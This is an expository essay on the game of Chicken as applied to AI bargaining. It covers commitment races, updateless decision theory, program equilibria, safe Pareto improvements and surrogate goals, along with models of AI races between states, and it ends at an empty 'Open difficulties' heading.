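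Stefan Torges, writing for the Center on Long-Term Risk, imagines the Cuban missile crisis with a superintelligent Kennedy and a superintelligent Khrushchev. Both real governments would have regarded nuclear war as a moral catastrophe. Torges thinks each would probably have preferred complete surrender to nuclear war, which is the preference Chicken requires, yet they came close to war anyway. He thinks AI systems might do the same, even if each faithfully pursued its developer's aims and bargained with superhuman skill.

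Even two brilliant bargainers can disagree about which efficient deal to accept and whether the other is bluffing. Torges argues that both questions have many reasonable answers and that individual rationality doesn't determine which one to choose. He describes incompatibility problems "all the way down", because any rule for choosing between deals would favour one bargainer, so they would have to bargain over the rule too.

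This argument works better for the Battle of the Sexes, which Torges uses to illustrate it, than for Chicken. Two friends can fail to meet however much they both want to, but a superintelligent Khrushchev could always avoid the war by withdrawing. Torges replies that an AI might have committed to refusing unfair terms so that others wouldn't exploit it, or might have learned to do so in training. In that case, the leaders' intelligence during the crisis matters less than their earlier commitments.

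A contributor to the web forum LessWrong used Chicken to analyse blackmail. A victim who gives in loses 2, and the blackmailer gains 1. If the victim refuses, the blackmailer carries out the threat and both lose 10.

| | Victim gives in | Victim refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Blackmailer threatens** | **1, −2** | −10, −10 |
| **Blackmailer does nothing** | 0, 0 | **0, 0** |

As in Chicken, each side has an equilibrium it prefers and gains by committing first. But this isn't quite Chicken, because a victim whom nobody threatens gets 0 either way.

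Critics objected that blackmail happens in stages. Once the victim has refused, carrying out the threat only lowers the blackmailer's payoff by 10. The contributor replied that both sides can choose their policies in advance, such as carrying out every threat or refusing every demand. If neither policy depends on the other, the two sides are playing a simultaneous game. The example extends Chicken to any situation in which one agent can harm another at a loss to itself. With these payoffs, the blackmailer benefits from making threats only if the victim gives in more than ten times in eleven, so occasional refusals are enough to deter a blackmailer who knows the victim sometimes refuses.

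### Best beforehand, wasteful afterwards

DiGiovanni challenges a common argument that very capable AI systems would never fight. The argument is that fighting destroys value, so there is always a settlement both sides would have preferred, and clever agents would find it. Clifton's agenda describes one such settlement. Suppose two countries dispute a territory worth 100 to each. The first has a 60% chance of winning a war, and fighting would reduce each side's payoff by 20. The first can expect 40 from the war and the second 20. If they let a simulated war decide who gets the territory, they can expect 60 and 40.

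DiGiovanni accepts that fighting is wasteful in hindsight (*ex post*), but the bargainers have to choose *ex ante*, before they know what the other will do. The simulated war requires them to agree on the odds, and each has a reason to exaggerate its strength. Even if they have no secrets, the simulated war isn't the only settlement that would leave both better off. If war is terrible enough, each side can argue that both would gain even if it got everything. They can therefore agree that a deal is better than a war and still fight over which deal to make.

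A side that waits to hear the other's demand and adapts its own can't put any pressure on the other side. Suppose two AI systems are dividing 100 and get nothing if their demands are incompatible. The first thinks that 70% of the systems it might meet would adapt to a firm demand, while 30% would insist on half. If it firmly demands 90, it can expect 0.7 × 90 = 63, which is more than the 50 it would get from either kind by asking for half.

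Demanding 90 is the best choice beforehand, even though it will turn out to be the wrong one 30% of the time. If the second system has the same beliefs about the first, both demand 90 and get nothing. The best choice depends on the systems' beliefs and on how bad conflict is for them. Demanding 90 is better than asking for half only if more than about 56% of possible opponents would adapt. If conflict were worth −50 instead of 0, demanding 90 would be worth 48 on average, slightly less than asking for half.

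DiGiovanni calls this kind of standoff "True Chicken" when the two sides have unrelated values. People who imagine the two drivers often assume that they care about each other a little, or at least share a sense of fair play, which makes compromise seem natural. The example of an AI meeting an amoral alien removes that assumption, because neither side has a reason to compromise if it can avoid doing so.

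The argument shows how capable agents could fight, but not that they usually would. DiGiovanni expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict on the whole and doesn't expect aggressive demands to be the norm, because more kinds of agent will accept a fair demand than an unfair one. DiGiovanni claims that the harm conflict would cause isn't enough by itself to justify confidence that AI systems would avoid it.

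### Updatelessness in Chicken

Some people expect advanced AI systems to avoid this problem by using updateless decision theory, which Kokotajlo mentions. An agent using this theory follows the policy that looked best before it learned its situation.

The standard illustration is a coin toss by a stranger who can predict what people will do. If the coin lands heads, the stranger asks for $100. If it lands tails, the stranger pays $1,000, but only to someone who would have paid on heads. A person who has seen the coin land heads gains nothing by paying, but before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 1/2 × $1,000 − 1/2 × $100 = $450. An updateless agent pays on heads because it still follows that policy.

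In Chicken, a driver who always adapts to the other's choice will yield to anyone who goes Straight regardless. An updateless driver who expects mostly adaptable opponents will therefore choose to go Straight whatever the other driver does.

If both drivers do this, they are back in simultaneous Chicken. Neither driver's choice depends on the other's, just as if they had no information about each other. Each goes Straight if its prior, the belief it started with, gave the other more than a 2/3 chance of swerving. Nothing ensures that the two drivers' priors will lead them to compatible choices.

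Martín Soto uses Chicken to argue that updateless agents face a trade-off. An agent that learns more can choose better, but it becomes easier to manipulate if its choices depend on what it learns. This can give it a reason to commit before thinking much, as in Kokotajlo's commitment races. It can't avoid the trade-off by learning everything and then deciding which facts to use, because that decision would also depend on what it had learned.

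DiGiovanni grants that updatelessness could prevent some foolish commitments. Suppose an AI insists on one formula for fairness only because it has never considered another. An "open-minded" updateless agent would reconsider, because its earlier self would have wanted it to consider an idea it had missed. This might prevent the war between Kokotajlo's two systems. Open-mindedness wouldn't help if an agent understood all the alternatives and still expected to gain by ignoring the other's demand.

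### Can information hurt a rational agent?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about advanced AI, objected that Soto had made updateless agents sound afraid of learning. In his view, a rational agent doesn't need to stay ignorant unless an opponent would punish it for knowing something, and he thinks such an opponent would lose by doing so. Otherwise, the agent can learn a fact and then respond as its earlier self would have wanted, which may mean not responding at all. An agent that learns the other driver has committed to Straight doesn't have to swerve.

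Soto agreed that updateless agents can learn but said the trade-off remains. An agent must decide in advance how its actions will depend on what it learns. If its actions depend on the opponent's choice, the opponent may exploit that, and if they don't, the agent may crash. Which policy is better depends on the opponents the agent expects to meet, so two agents with different priors can each follow Yudkowsky's advice and still choose policies that clash.

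Yudkowsky's description of updatelessness is right, but it doesn't answer Soto's question about how two updateless agents would coordinate. Yudkowsky expects superintelligent agents to solve that problem too. Soto points out that some problems get harder as the agents get smarter. A stronger Go program can beat a human more easily, but not a copy of itself. Similarly, more capable bargainers can find better ways to cooperate and to take advantage of each other. Soto's Go comparison doesn't show which ability will improve faster.

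### Fair demands and graded refusals

An agent could also commit to a fair demand and refuse unfair ones in proportion to how unfair they are, as Yudkowsky has advocated. Suppose an agent thinks that half of 100 is fair, and the other side asks for 60. If the agent accepts with probability 5/6, the other side can expect 60 × 5/6 = 50, the same as from a fair demand. If the agent accepts slightly less often, the other side can expect less from asking for 60 than from asking for 50.

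| The other side asks for | The agent accepts at most | Chance of conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | 91% | 9% |
| 60 | 83% | 17% |
| 75 | 67% | 33% |
| 90 | 56% | 44% |

An opponent who knows it faces this policy can't gain by being greedy, and an honest disagreement does little damage. If the other side sincerely believes that 55 is fair, the two still reach a deal about nine times in ten, whereas Kokotajlo's systems would have gone to war over the same difference.

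DiGiovanni objects that the policy deters only opponents who choose their demands in response to it. The agent didn't choose its own policy in response to its opponents' policies, because that would have made it exploitable. An opponent may reason the same way and decide to demand 90 before learning who it will face.

A numerical example supports this objection. Suppose the agent's refusals leave anyone who asks for 90 with an average of 49, when they could have had 50. Asking for 90 then loses 1 against this agent, but gains 40 against one that simply gives in. An opponent who doesn't know which kind it will meet does better by asking for 90 as long as more than one in 41 gives in. Agents could refuse more often to discourage such opponents, but they would then fight more often too. Graded refusal works well if nearly everyone practises it, but DiGiovanni doubts that they would.

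Yudkowsky has also suggested a procedure for agents who disagree about what is fair. Each starts with the outcome it considers fair, then lists others that are worse for itself and slightly worse for the other agent. For example, an agent might offer payoffs of 100 to each side, then 98 for itself and 99 for the other, then 96 and 98. Unless one of them has a very skewed idea of fairness, they should find an outcome both accept, which wastes some value but is much better than a conflict. Neither can gain by exaggerating its claims.

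DiGiovanni thinks that some agents would refuse to take part in the procedure. For example, an AI called Clippy might expect its opponent, Friendly, to back down. If Clippy joins the procedure, Friendly no longer has to fear a harmful conflict and might demand more, so Clippy may prefer to stay out. Friendly could promise not to raise its demand, but Clippy would have to verify what Friendly would have demanded if Clippy had stayed out, which is much harder than checking what Friendly actually demands.

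### Going Straight against a bully

A participant in the discussion of Soto's argument proposed a harsher policy for Chicken. A driver following it first offers to let something like a coin toss decide who yields. If the other driver has already committed to Straight, the first driver sometimes goes Straight too, often enough that committing is a mistake.

In the running example, each driver can expect 4.5 from the coin toss. If the first driver answers a bully by going Straight with probability r, the bully can expect 7(1 − r). This is less than 4.5 when r is more than 5/14, or about 36%. If the policy fails to deter the bully, the first driver can expect only about 1.29 when r is near 5/14, instead of the 2 from swerving.

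Whether the policy is worth that loss depends on how many would-be bullies notice it and change their behaviour. In this example, it is worthwhile if at least slightly more than 2/9 of them accept the coin toss instead. A worse crash makes the threat more effective but also more harmful to the driver who carries it out. With the crash payoff at −100, the driver has to go Straight only about 2.3% of the time, but the policy is worthwhile only if nearly half of would-be bullies accept the coin toss.

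This is a strong reply to the claim that a rational driver must give in, because a policy that looks foolish after the bully has committed may have been the best one to adopt beforehand. Yudkowsky's view also implies that the driver need not give in, since an agent that learns of a commitment can still refuse to reward it.

Soto didn't deny that such policies could help. But the bully may also have chosen a policy in advance, such as punishing anyone whose idea of fairness differs too much from its own. Both drivers then go Straight to discourage what they each see as bullying. The first driver's refusal to yield makes sense only if enough opponents would respond to it, and Soto sees no rule that settles this for every possible set of beliefs.

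### Would capable agents agree on what is fair?

Each of these replies works much better if agents share an idea of fairness. Equal division is an obvious candidate, and DiGiovanni concedes that evolution tends to select for a preference for it. Capable agents also tend to converge on the best method for many kinds of problem, so they might do the same for bargaining.

DiGiovanni doubts this because the best way to bargain depends on whom an agent expects to meet. An AI that developed among opponents who give in easily would learn to demand a lot, while one surrounded by stubborn opponents would learn caution. Both could be excellent bargainers in their own surroundings. Even if they shared a decision theory, they could use different evidence about each other or different shortcuts in their reasoning. AI systems might also face high-stakes negotiations long before they were capable enough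 to sort out such differences.

Torges finds a human parallel in experiments with the ultimatum game. Western university students' average offers were usually 42% to 48% of the money, while the averages across fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25% to 57%. Torges also cites research in which people generally cooperated less with people from other cultures than with people from their own, but regards it as weak evidence because people may just distrust strangers. AI systems that learn from much the same human writing might differ less than these societies do. Still, the 25 language models Affonso tested differed greatly in how cooperative they were, although most avoided crashes.

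Torges thinks today's developers may find it easier to agree than their future AI systems would. Developers know less about which standard of fairness would benefit them, so they have less reason to fight over it. They could train their systems to bargain in compatible ways or build a single system together. Either plan would still require them to agree on terms.

Soto thought it less likely than not that most superintelligent systems would coordinate easily from the start, but considered coordination between systems that interact directly one of the more likely possibilities. Soto also thought most deliberation was safe in practice, which would give agents time to discover that they should cooperate. Soto and Yudkowsky therefore disagree mainly about how often agents would commit before discovering this.

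### Is an AI race a game of Chicken?

Writers also use these games to describe competition between countries or companies to build powerful AI, and many choose the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts with a single-round version in which the United States and China sabotage each other, although both would grow faster if they cooperated. Cobben and colleagues also class capability races as Prisoner's Dilemmas and reserve Chicken for brinkmanship.

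Whether a race is a Prisoner's Dilemma or a game of Chicken depends on what Clifton calls fear. If stopping while a rival continues is worse than both sides racing, the race is a Prisoner's Dilemma. If the race is so dangerous that stopping alone is better, it is Chicken. Both models assume that each side would prefer to race if the other stopped.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) shows how the game can change with the value assigned to a mutual race. It starts with the payoffs as seen by people who want their country to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the most competent humans at every cognitive task. For them, racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, a mutual race 2 and stopping alone 0. The paper then lowers the value of a mutual race to 1 because of the risk of war or of losing control of the AI. A footnote adds that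 human extinction might be much worse than a rival's dominance. If so, a mutual race would be worth less than stopping alone, and the game would become Chicken.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't develop that version. They argue instead that winning may not bring complete dominance, and they reduce the value of racing alone to 3. That also removes the greed, since a country no longer gains by racing against a rival that has stopped. With both changes and the footnote's ordering, stopping would never be worse than racing, and neither game would fit.

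The post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes Hunter Ash, who argues that building a superintelligent AI is like building and firing a nuclear weapon in a single act. A country that holds back can't retaliate after its rival succeeds, so Ash thinks it has to race unless the chance of disaster is well above 50%.

The post's answer is a model in which winning is worth W, losing is worth −W, and losing control of the AI is worth −d to everyone. Whoever builds the AI loses control of it with probability q, whether or not anyone else is racing. If its rival holds back, a country prefers to hold back too when q exceeds W / (W + d). If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is only 10%. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma below the threshold and a Stag Hunt above it.

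This model never produces a game of Chicken because one country holding back doesn't make disaster any less likely. The rival's project carries the same risk as a race would, and the country that held back has given up its chance of winning. But racing may lead both sides to neglect safety, in which case a lone developer would be less likely to lose control. The table allows for this, with winning worth 100, losing −100 and disaster −1,000.

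| Risk with one developer | Risk in a race | Race alone | Both stop | Stop alone | Both race | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 45 | 0 | −145 | −50 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 5% | 10% | 45 | 0 | −145 | −100 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 5% | 20% | 45 | 0 | −145 | −200 | Chicken |
| 20% | 20% | −120 | 0 | −280 | −200 | Stag Hunt |

If the risk is 5% when one side races alone, the game becomes Chicken once the risk when both race exceeds 14.5%. If losing cost only 20 instead of 100, the threshold would fall to about 10.5%. Chicken therefore describes a race between companies or friendly countries better than one between enemies who expect the winner to dominate the loser. It also requires racing alone to be fairly safe, because otherwise nobody would want to do it.

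*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a different result by increasing the harm a catastrophe would do. In its model, a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, while one that pauses to maximise safety has none. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race with moderate uncertainty, the paper's formulas imply that both race when the harm from a catastrophe is less than about 0.76 times the value of a safe win. Between 0.76 and 2.16 times that value, each state does best to copy the other, as in a Stag Hunt. Above 2.16, both pause.

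In a game of Chicken, a state would pause if its rival raced and race if its rival paused. The formulas never produce both choices if losing control does any harm, because a danger great enough to make a state pause against a racing rival also makes it unwilling to race alone. When the states are unequal, the leader may pause while the weaker state races to catch up. This looks like one driver swerving, but the states' different positions determine which one pauses.

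*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a further reason to doubt the comparison with Chicken. If a catastrophe would harm everyone equally, that harm appears in every player's payoff and cancels out when each decides whether to wait, so a bigger catastrophe doesn't discourage racing. In Chicken, a driver can prevent the crash by swerving, but a country that stops can't prevent its rival from causing a disaster. The cancellation depends on that assumption, and it fails if stopping makes the rival more careful or more likely to stop.

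Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that stopping would have this effect, because a country that races convinces its rivals that they must race too. Katzke and Futerman (2024) also reject the Prisoner's Dilemma as a model of the race. They call it a "trust dilemma", in which states can cooperate if they trust each other. If they are right, each side mainly needs reassurance and a way to check that the other has stopped.

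But the two sides would still have to agree on terms. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China won't accept a deal to slow AI development that would leave it permanently in second place, and that the United States must therefore be prepared to use a threat to encourage a mutual deal. Both countries might prefer any of several agreements to an uncontrolled race but still hold out for different ones. Chicken may therefore describe the negotiations over a pause better than it describes the race itself.

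## Could AI systems that read each other's code avoid the crash?

A driver who throws out the steering wheel will go Straight whatever the other driver does. A computer program can make a more flexible commitment, because its instructions can depend on the text of the other player's program. If AI systems could show each other their code, each could work out how the other would respond before either acted. That might seem to remove the uncertainty that makes Chicken dangerous.

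### Programs that compare their texts

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) studies games in which each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. Each program can read the other's text before it selects an action. These games are now called program games, and they use the mathematician John von Neumann's idea that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read and compare.

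Tennenholtz proposed a program for the Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. In the version of the game with a crash payoff of 3, each player gets 6 if both submit this program. A player who submits anything else gets at most 3, because the texts differ and the other program defects. Neither player gains by switching, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. The programs don't get stuck in a loop, because they can compare texts without running each other.

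The same method makes the compromise stable in Chicken, which talking could not do. Suppose each program swerves if the other program's text matches its own and goes Straight if it doesn't. Each driver then gets 6, while a driver who submits a different program faces an opponent who goes Straight and gets at most 2.

Unfortunately, the method makes many other outcomes stable too. Tennenholtz proved that these programs can stabilise any outcome the players could produce by choosing or randomising independently, as long as each player gets at least the payoff they could guarantee themselves against an opponent trying to minimise it. In the running example that payoff is 2, so all four of the following arrangements are equilibria.

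| What the matching programs do | Driver 1 expects | Driver 2 expects | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both swerve | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Driver 2 swerves, Driver 1 swerves half the time | 6.5 | 4 | 0 |
| Driver 2 swerves, Driver 1 goes Straight | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Each swerves a quarter of the time | 2.06 | 2.06 | 56% |

Identical programs can give the drivers different roles because each program can check which driver it is playing for.

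Tennenholtz's theorem also gives the Prisoner's Dilemma many equilibria, but choosing between them is less dangerous there. Without programs, both players would defect and get 3, which is also what they get if their programs don't match. They therefore have an agreed starting point to improve on. Two drivers in Chicken have no such starting point, and they crash if their programs don't match. If each submits a program that would give its own driver 7, the texts differ and both go Straight.

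### Programs that look for proofs

Comparing texts is also fragile, since one extra space would make two otherwise identical programs fail to match. A program could instead try to prove what the other will do. The post *Modal Chicken* defines four such programs using provability logic, the study of what formal systems can prove about their own proofs.

SwerveBot always swerves and NerveBot never does. CarefulBot is meant to swerve only if its opponent doesn't. Its results in the post match those of a program that goes Straight if it can prove its opponent will swerve, and otherwise swerves. Suppose CarefulBot plays a copy of itself and proves that the copy will swerve. It would then go Straight, but the copy, running the same code, would too, so the proof would be wrong. If the system proves only true statements, no such proof exists, so both swerve.

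AstuteBot looks for a proof that if it goes Straight, the opponent will be able to prove this and will swerve in response. It goes Straight if it finds the proof and swerves otherwise. It therefore swerves against NerveBot and a copy of itself, but goes Straight against CarefulBot, which swerves.

With the running payoffs, the program in each row gets the following against the program in each column.

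| | SwerveBot | NerveBot | CarefulBot | AstuteBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SwerveBot** | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **NerveBot** | 7 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| **CarefulBot** | 7 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| **AstuteBot** | 7 | 2 | 7 | 6 |

AstuteBot never does worse than SwerveBot or CarefulBot, which leaves a choice between AstuteBot and NerveBot. Two AstuteBots get 6 each, and two NerveBots get 0 each. When one meets the other, NerveBot gets 7 and AstuteBot gets 2. These are the payoffs of the original game, so the drivers are playing Chicken again when they choose which program to submit.

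The post's author was new to this kind of logic and unsure of the proofs, but the conclusion doesn't depend on AstuteBot's details. Any program that swerves against both NerveBot and its own copies leads to the same choice. Tennenholtz's program avoids this by going Straight against NerveBot, so nobody gains by submitting NerveBot. Anyone who submits it anyway will crash.

### Before and after the programs are known

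Players in a program game submit their programs simultaneously, but DiGiovanni's 2026 model of AI bargaining does not assume this. In the model, two AI agents, Alice and Bob, go through two phases. The second phase begins at time T, the first moment when each agent knows which single program the other has committed to.

After T, the programs bargain. Each agent reports its demands and what it will do if they can't agree, such as leaving the disputed resource alone or fighting. For example, Alice's program might demand everything if she can prove that Bob's program would eventually accept, and otherwise accept no less than half and fight if they can't agree. Bargaining ends when the agents' demands are compatible or both agents have locked in incompatible demands.

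Before T, the agents decide what to commit to and when. They don't have to choose a whole program at once. Alice could start by promising never to accept less than half, or by handing her later decisions to a successor trained to follow a particular decision theory. She can also spend the time thinking or developing better ways to prove that a commitment binds her.

Finally, each agent can choose whether to learn about the other's commitments. Suppose Alice wants to use a sophisticated program but can't yet prove to Bob that she will. Bob might use the delay to commit to a high demand, but only if he expects this to influence her. If she avoids learning about his commitments until she is ready, she removes his reason to do it, much as a driver does by putting on a blindfold. But Bob may be doing the same, and then both could lock in high demands without knowing that the other has.

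The model assumes that every commitment is fully credible and that the agents have no private information about things like their military strength. It also leaves out reputation and the choices of the agents' developers. Private information is a common cause of conflict, but *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) shows how programs could deal with it.

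In one of DiGiovanni and Clifton's examples, a country could avoid a war by proving that its army is strong. But inspectors would also discover the army's weak point, so the country keeps them out and the war goes ahead. A program could solve this by revealing the information only to a program that is committed to a particular settlement. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such programs make every efficient outcome achievable in equilibrium, provided each side expects at least as much as it could get if the other tried to punish it. The two sides would still have to choose between these outcomes.

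### Why Alice and Bob may still clash

Suppose Alice and Bob have no secrets and can bind themselves to any program they like. DiGiovanni asks why they wouldn't always make compatible demands.

Bob could avoid a crash by reading Alice's program before he chooses his own, perhaps on a trusted server where she has registered it. If hers goes Straight, he swerves. But Alice can anticipate that anyone who reads her program first is probably planning to adapt to it, so she has a reason to include a clause that demands more from people who looked. If her program can't tell whether Bob looked, she can watch the server and lock in a high demand as soon as he visits.

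In the running example, the clause would make Alice's program go Straight against anyone who looked, leaving Bob with 2. If he doesn't look, he can still get at least 2 by swerving, and he will get more if her program sometimes swerves against people who didn't look. So he has no reason to look. But without looking, he is playing ordinary Chicken, where he and Alice crash if each is confident enough that the other will swerve.

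Bob could instead commit, without looking, to a program that lowers its demand whenever it detects a clash. Alice then has a reason to demand more from programs that back down, which is how AstuteBot takes advantage of CarefulBot. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes the same difficulty in its research agenda on safe Pareto improvements. Two AI systems that have each demanded 60% of a resource could avoid a conflict by promising to withdraw any demand that clashes. But each may keep its demand unconditional for fear that the promise would encourage the other to ask for more.

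A shared decision procedure could also prevent a clash, but even very capable agents might not have one. DiGiovanni claims only that reading each other's programs doesn't rule out a clash, not that one is inevitable. Like any firm demand, Alice's clauses help her only if enough of the agents she might meet will adapt.

### Why not assume an equilibrium?

Most bargaining theory would predict that Alice and Bob reach a Nash equilibrium, which requires each to predict the other's program correctly. DiGiovanni thinks anyone who wants to understand how AI systems would bargain should drop this requirement early on, because agents have a reason to avoid finding out what the other's program is. If Bob reads Alice's program and yields to it, they reach the equilibrium he likes least. DiGiovanni would instead ask what each agent might plausibly believe about the other, and which program looks best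 given those beliefs.

Defenders of equilibrium can reply that rational agents learn to predict each other. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that players who keep repeating a game eventually play something close to a Nash equilibrium, as long as their initial beliefs don't rule out what actually happens. DiGiovanni answers that Alice has to predict what Bob will do in this negotiation. Bob's past choices depended on beliefs he may since have revised, and he probably made those choices when much less was at stake. This answer is good for a one-off dispute over territory but weaker for trading algorithms that make thousands of similar deals, and DiGiovanni's model counts both as bargaining.

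Alice might also predict Bob by asking what she would do in his place. DiGiovanni doubts that all rational agents reason similarly enough for this to work, and expects them to form clusters whose members can accurately predict only each other. Copies of the same AI model could form such a cluster, but systems from rival developers might not.

A third defence is that equilibrium describes how people behave. DiGiovanni points out that people often depart from it, even in simple games. The evidence from Chicken is more mixed. When Duffy and Feltovich's players had no information about each other, they crashed almost as often as the mixed equilibrium predicts. But this also means players can be near an equilibrium and still crash often, so Alice and Bob would have a reason to prepare for a clash even if DiGiovanni were wrong about equilibrium.

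### Making the crash less harmful

The parties can agree in advance on a less harmful substitute for the crash. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how parties bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, however they would have bargained without it. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduces the idea with an example in which two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert with oil under it.

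Each country can raise an army and either claim the desert or only defend its existing territory. A country gets 2 if it alone claims the desert, 1 if neither does, 0 if only the other does, and −3 if both do and go to war. This is a game of Chicken. A country could also go without an army, whether or not it sends its leader to claim the desert. But an armed rival would then invade, so having an army is always better.

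The countries leave the decision to expert commissions and can't predict what the commissions will decide. Before the commissions start work, both countries tell them not to raise an army. The commissions must also treat an outcome where both leaders claim the desert as if it were as bad as a war, worth −3. They now face a game with the same structure as before, so they should play it the same way. But if both leaders claim the desert, the result is a harmless meeting between them, and each country actually gets 1.

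This argument assumes that the commissions ignore any option that is always worse than another, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. It doesn't require anyone to predict which country would have won. Each country must also make its instructions conditional on the other giving matching ones, because otherwise a country that secretly kept its army could invade. Programs that read each other's code can check that the instructions match.

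The running example works similarly. Suppose the two drivers are AI systems acting for their owners, who can replace the crash with a harmless bump worth 3 to each owner. The table shows what happens in equilibrium, depending on how the AI drivers value the bump.

| If both go Straight | AI drivers value this at | Owners really get | Chance that both go Straight | Each owner expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
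| Crash | 0 | 0 | 1/9 | 4.67 |
| Bump, treated as a crash | 0 | 3 | 1/9 | 5 |
| Bump, valued correctly | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

The middle row is the safe Pareto improvement. The AI drivers are as cautious as before, so the owners gain 3 in one game in nine. If the drivers valued the bump at its true worth, they would be in a Prisoner's Dilemma and would both go Straight every time.

The owners gain even if the drivers don't play the mixed equilibrium. If two overconfident drivers both go Straight, the owners get 3 each instead of 0, and the other outcomes stay the same. An agreement to toss a coin has no such guarantee. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) points out that two players who each expect the other to swerve would both refuse it. A player who doesn't expect the other to swerve might also pretend to, hoping for better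 terms.

However, plain Chicken has no harmless substitute like the unarmed leaders, and Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that Oesterheld and Conitzer's method doesn't work without such extra options. Letting the drivers pay each other wouldn't help in the running example either. To preserve the structure of the game, any change has to scale or shift all of a driver's payoffs by the same rule. The compromise already has the highest total, so its payoffs of 6 and 6 can't change. A rule that leaves 6 unchanged and raises the payoffs below it would lower the 7.

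Bringing in an outside investor can solve this. Suppose the drivers play Chicken on paper but always swerve on the road, and then make payments so that each ends up with their payoff from the paper game. Swerving on the road gives them 12 between them. If only one driver swerves on paper, their paper payoffs total 9, so they have 3 left over. If they crash on paper, they have all 12 left over. They sell the right to this surplus to the investor before they play.

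An investor who expects the mixed equilibrium should be willing to pay up to 4/9 × 3 + 1/9 × 12 = 8/3. If the drivers split this equally, each expects 14/3 + 4/3 = 6, the same as if both always swerved. The scheme works only if payoffs can be transferred like money, the investor has no influence over the drivers, and the drivers don't learn the sale price until they have played.

### A decoy for threats

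A surrogate goal applies the same idea to blackmail. An AI system's owner designs it to care about something worthless, so that a blackmailer will threaten that instead of something valuable. The system should respond to either threat in the same way.

In the earlier blackmail example, the victim loses 2 and the blackmailer gains 1 if the victim gives in, and each loses 10 if the blackmailer carries out the threat. Suppose an AI system guards a warehouse and gives in to threats 95% of the time. Its owner also makes it care about an empty warehouse, and the blackmailer would lose 9.9 by destroying it.

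| Target of the threat | Owner's expected loss | Blackmailer's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Full warehouse | 2.4 | 0.45 |
| Empty warehouse | 1.9 | 0.455 |

The blackmailer slightly prefers to threaten the empty warehouse, and the owner loses nothing if it burns down. But if the AI system gave in less often because the warehouse was empty, the blackmailer would go back to threatening the full one. The empty warehouse must also be almost as expensive to attack as the full one, because the owner would invite more threats if destroying it cost the blackmailer very little.

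### A guaranteed minimum

A safe Pareto improvement helps everyone once they have all adopted it, but each party still has to want to adopt it. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) looked for conditions under which each party would independently choose to do so.

One approach uses "renegotiation programs", each of which contains an ordinary program that makes its side's demands. If both sides use renegotiation programs and their ordinary programs would produce a wasteful outcome, each proposes a replacement that is at least as good for both sides. If the proposals match, they adopt the replacement. Otherwise, they do what their ordinary programs would have done.

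In one example, two AI assistants are scheduling a meeting between their employers. Each employer has a different favourite time, worth 3 to that employer and 1 to the other. A third time is worth 1 to each, and not meeting is worth 0. Each assistant expects the other to be flexible and insists on its own employer's favourite, so there is no meeting. With renegotiation programs, they could settle on the third time.

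Unlike a program that lowers its demand after a clash, a renegotiation program doesn't reward the other side for asking for more. It compares what the two ordinary programs would have done and offers to replace only that result. If Alice's program demands more from Bob because he is willing to renegotiate, her program doesn't qualify for the replacement.

But Alice and Bob might propose different replacements, which would bring back the original bargaining problem. To reduce this risk, each can propose a whole set of acceptable outcomes, and a rule agreed in advance then picks an efficient one from those in both sets. Each set can depend on the other side's program, so that Alice doesn't offer a poor outcome to an agent that would have accepted one she prefers.

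DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, each player can use such a program without expecting to do any worse. If both players use one, each is guaranteed at least the payoff from their least preferred efficient outcome. In the running example, this is the payoff of 2 that a driver gets for yielding when the other does not.

After a crash, Alice's set would include every outcome that gives Bob exactly 2 and her at least 2. Bob's set would be the same with the roles reversed, so both sets would contain the outcome in which each gets 2. Alice's offer gives Bob no reason to bargain harder, because he could have had 2 by yielding. If she also offered the compromise, he would have a reason to hold out for 6 and reject outcomes that she likes better.

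Alice and Bob may agree on more than the minimum, but they aren't guaranteed to. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that players with certain beliefs end up barely above the minimum, even after many rounds of renegotiation. Each expects the other to make a generous offer in the last round, so each concedes very little before then.

The drivers may still crash even if each gets an average payoff of 2. None of the four outcomes in Chicken gives both drivers 2. Without a harmless substitute for the crash, they could get this average only from a lottery, such as one with a 4/9 chance of a coin toss to decide who yields and a 5/9 chance of a crash. If a crash is worth −100, a similar lottery has only a 2.4% chance of a crash. The guarantee therefore prevents far more crashes when a crash would be catastrophic.

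The proof assumes that both players know the payoffs, submit their programs at the same time and can read each other's code exactly. They must use the same rule for picking from the overlapping outcomes, but neither has a reason to prefer a particular rule. They must also choose a larger set of acceptable outcomes when doing so makes no difference to what they expect to get. Above all, they must believe that nobody will punish them for being willing to renegotiate. DiGiovanni and colleagues think this belief is reasonable because the other side would gain nothing by punishing them.

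### Open difficulties

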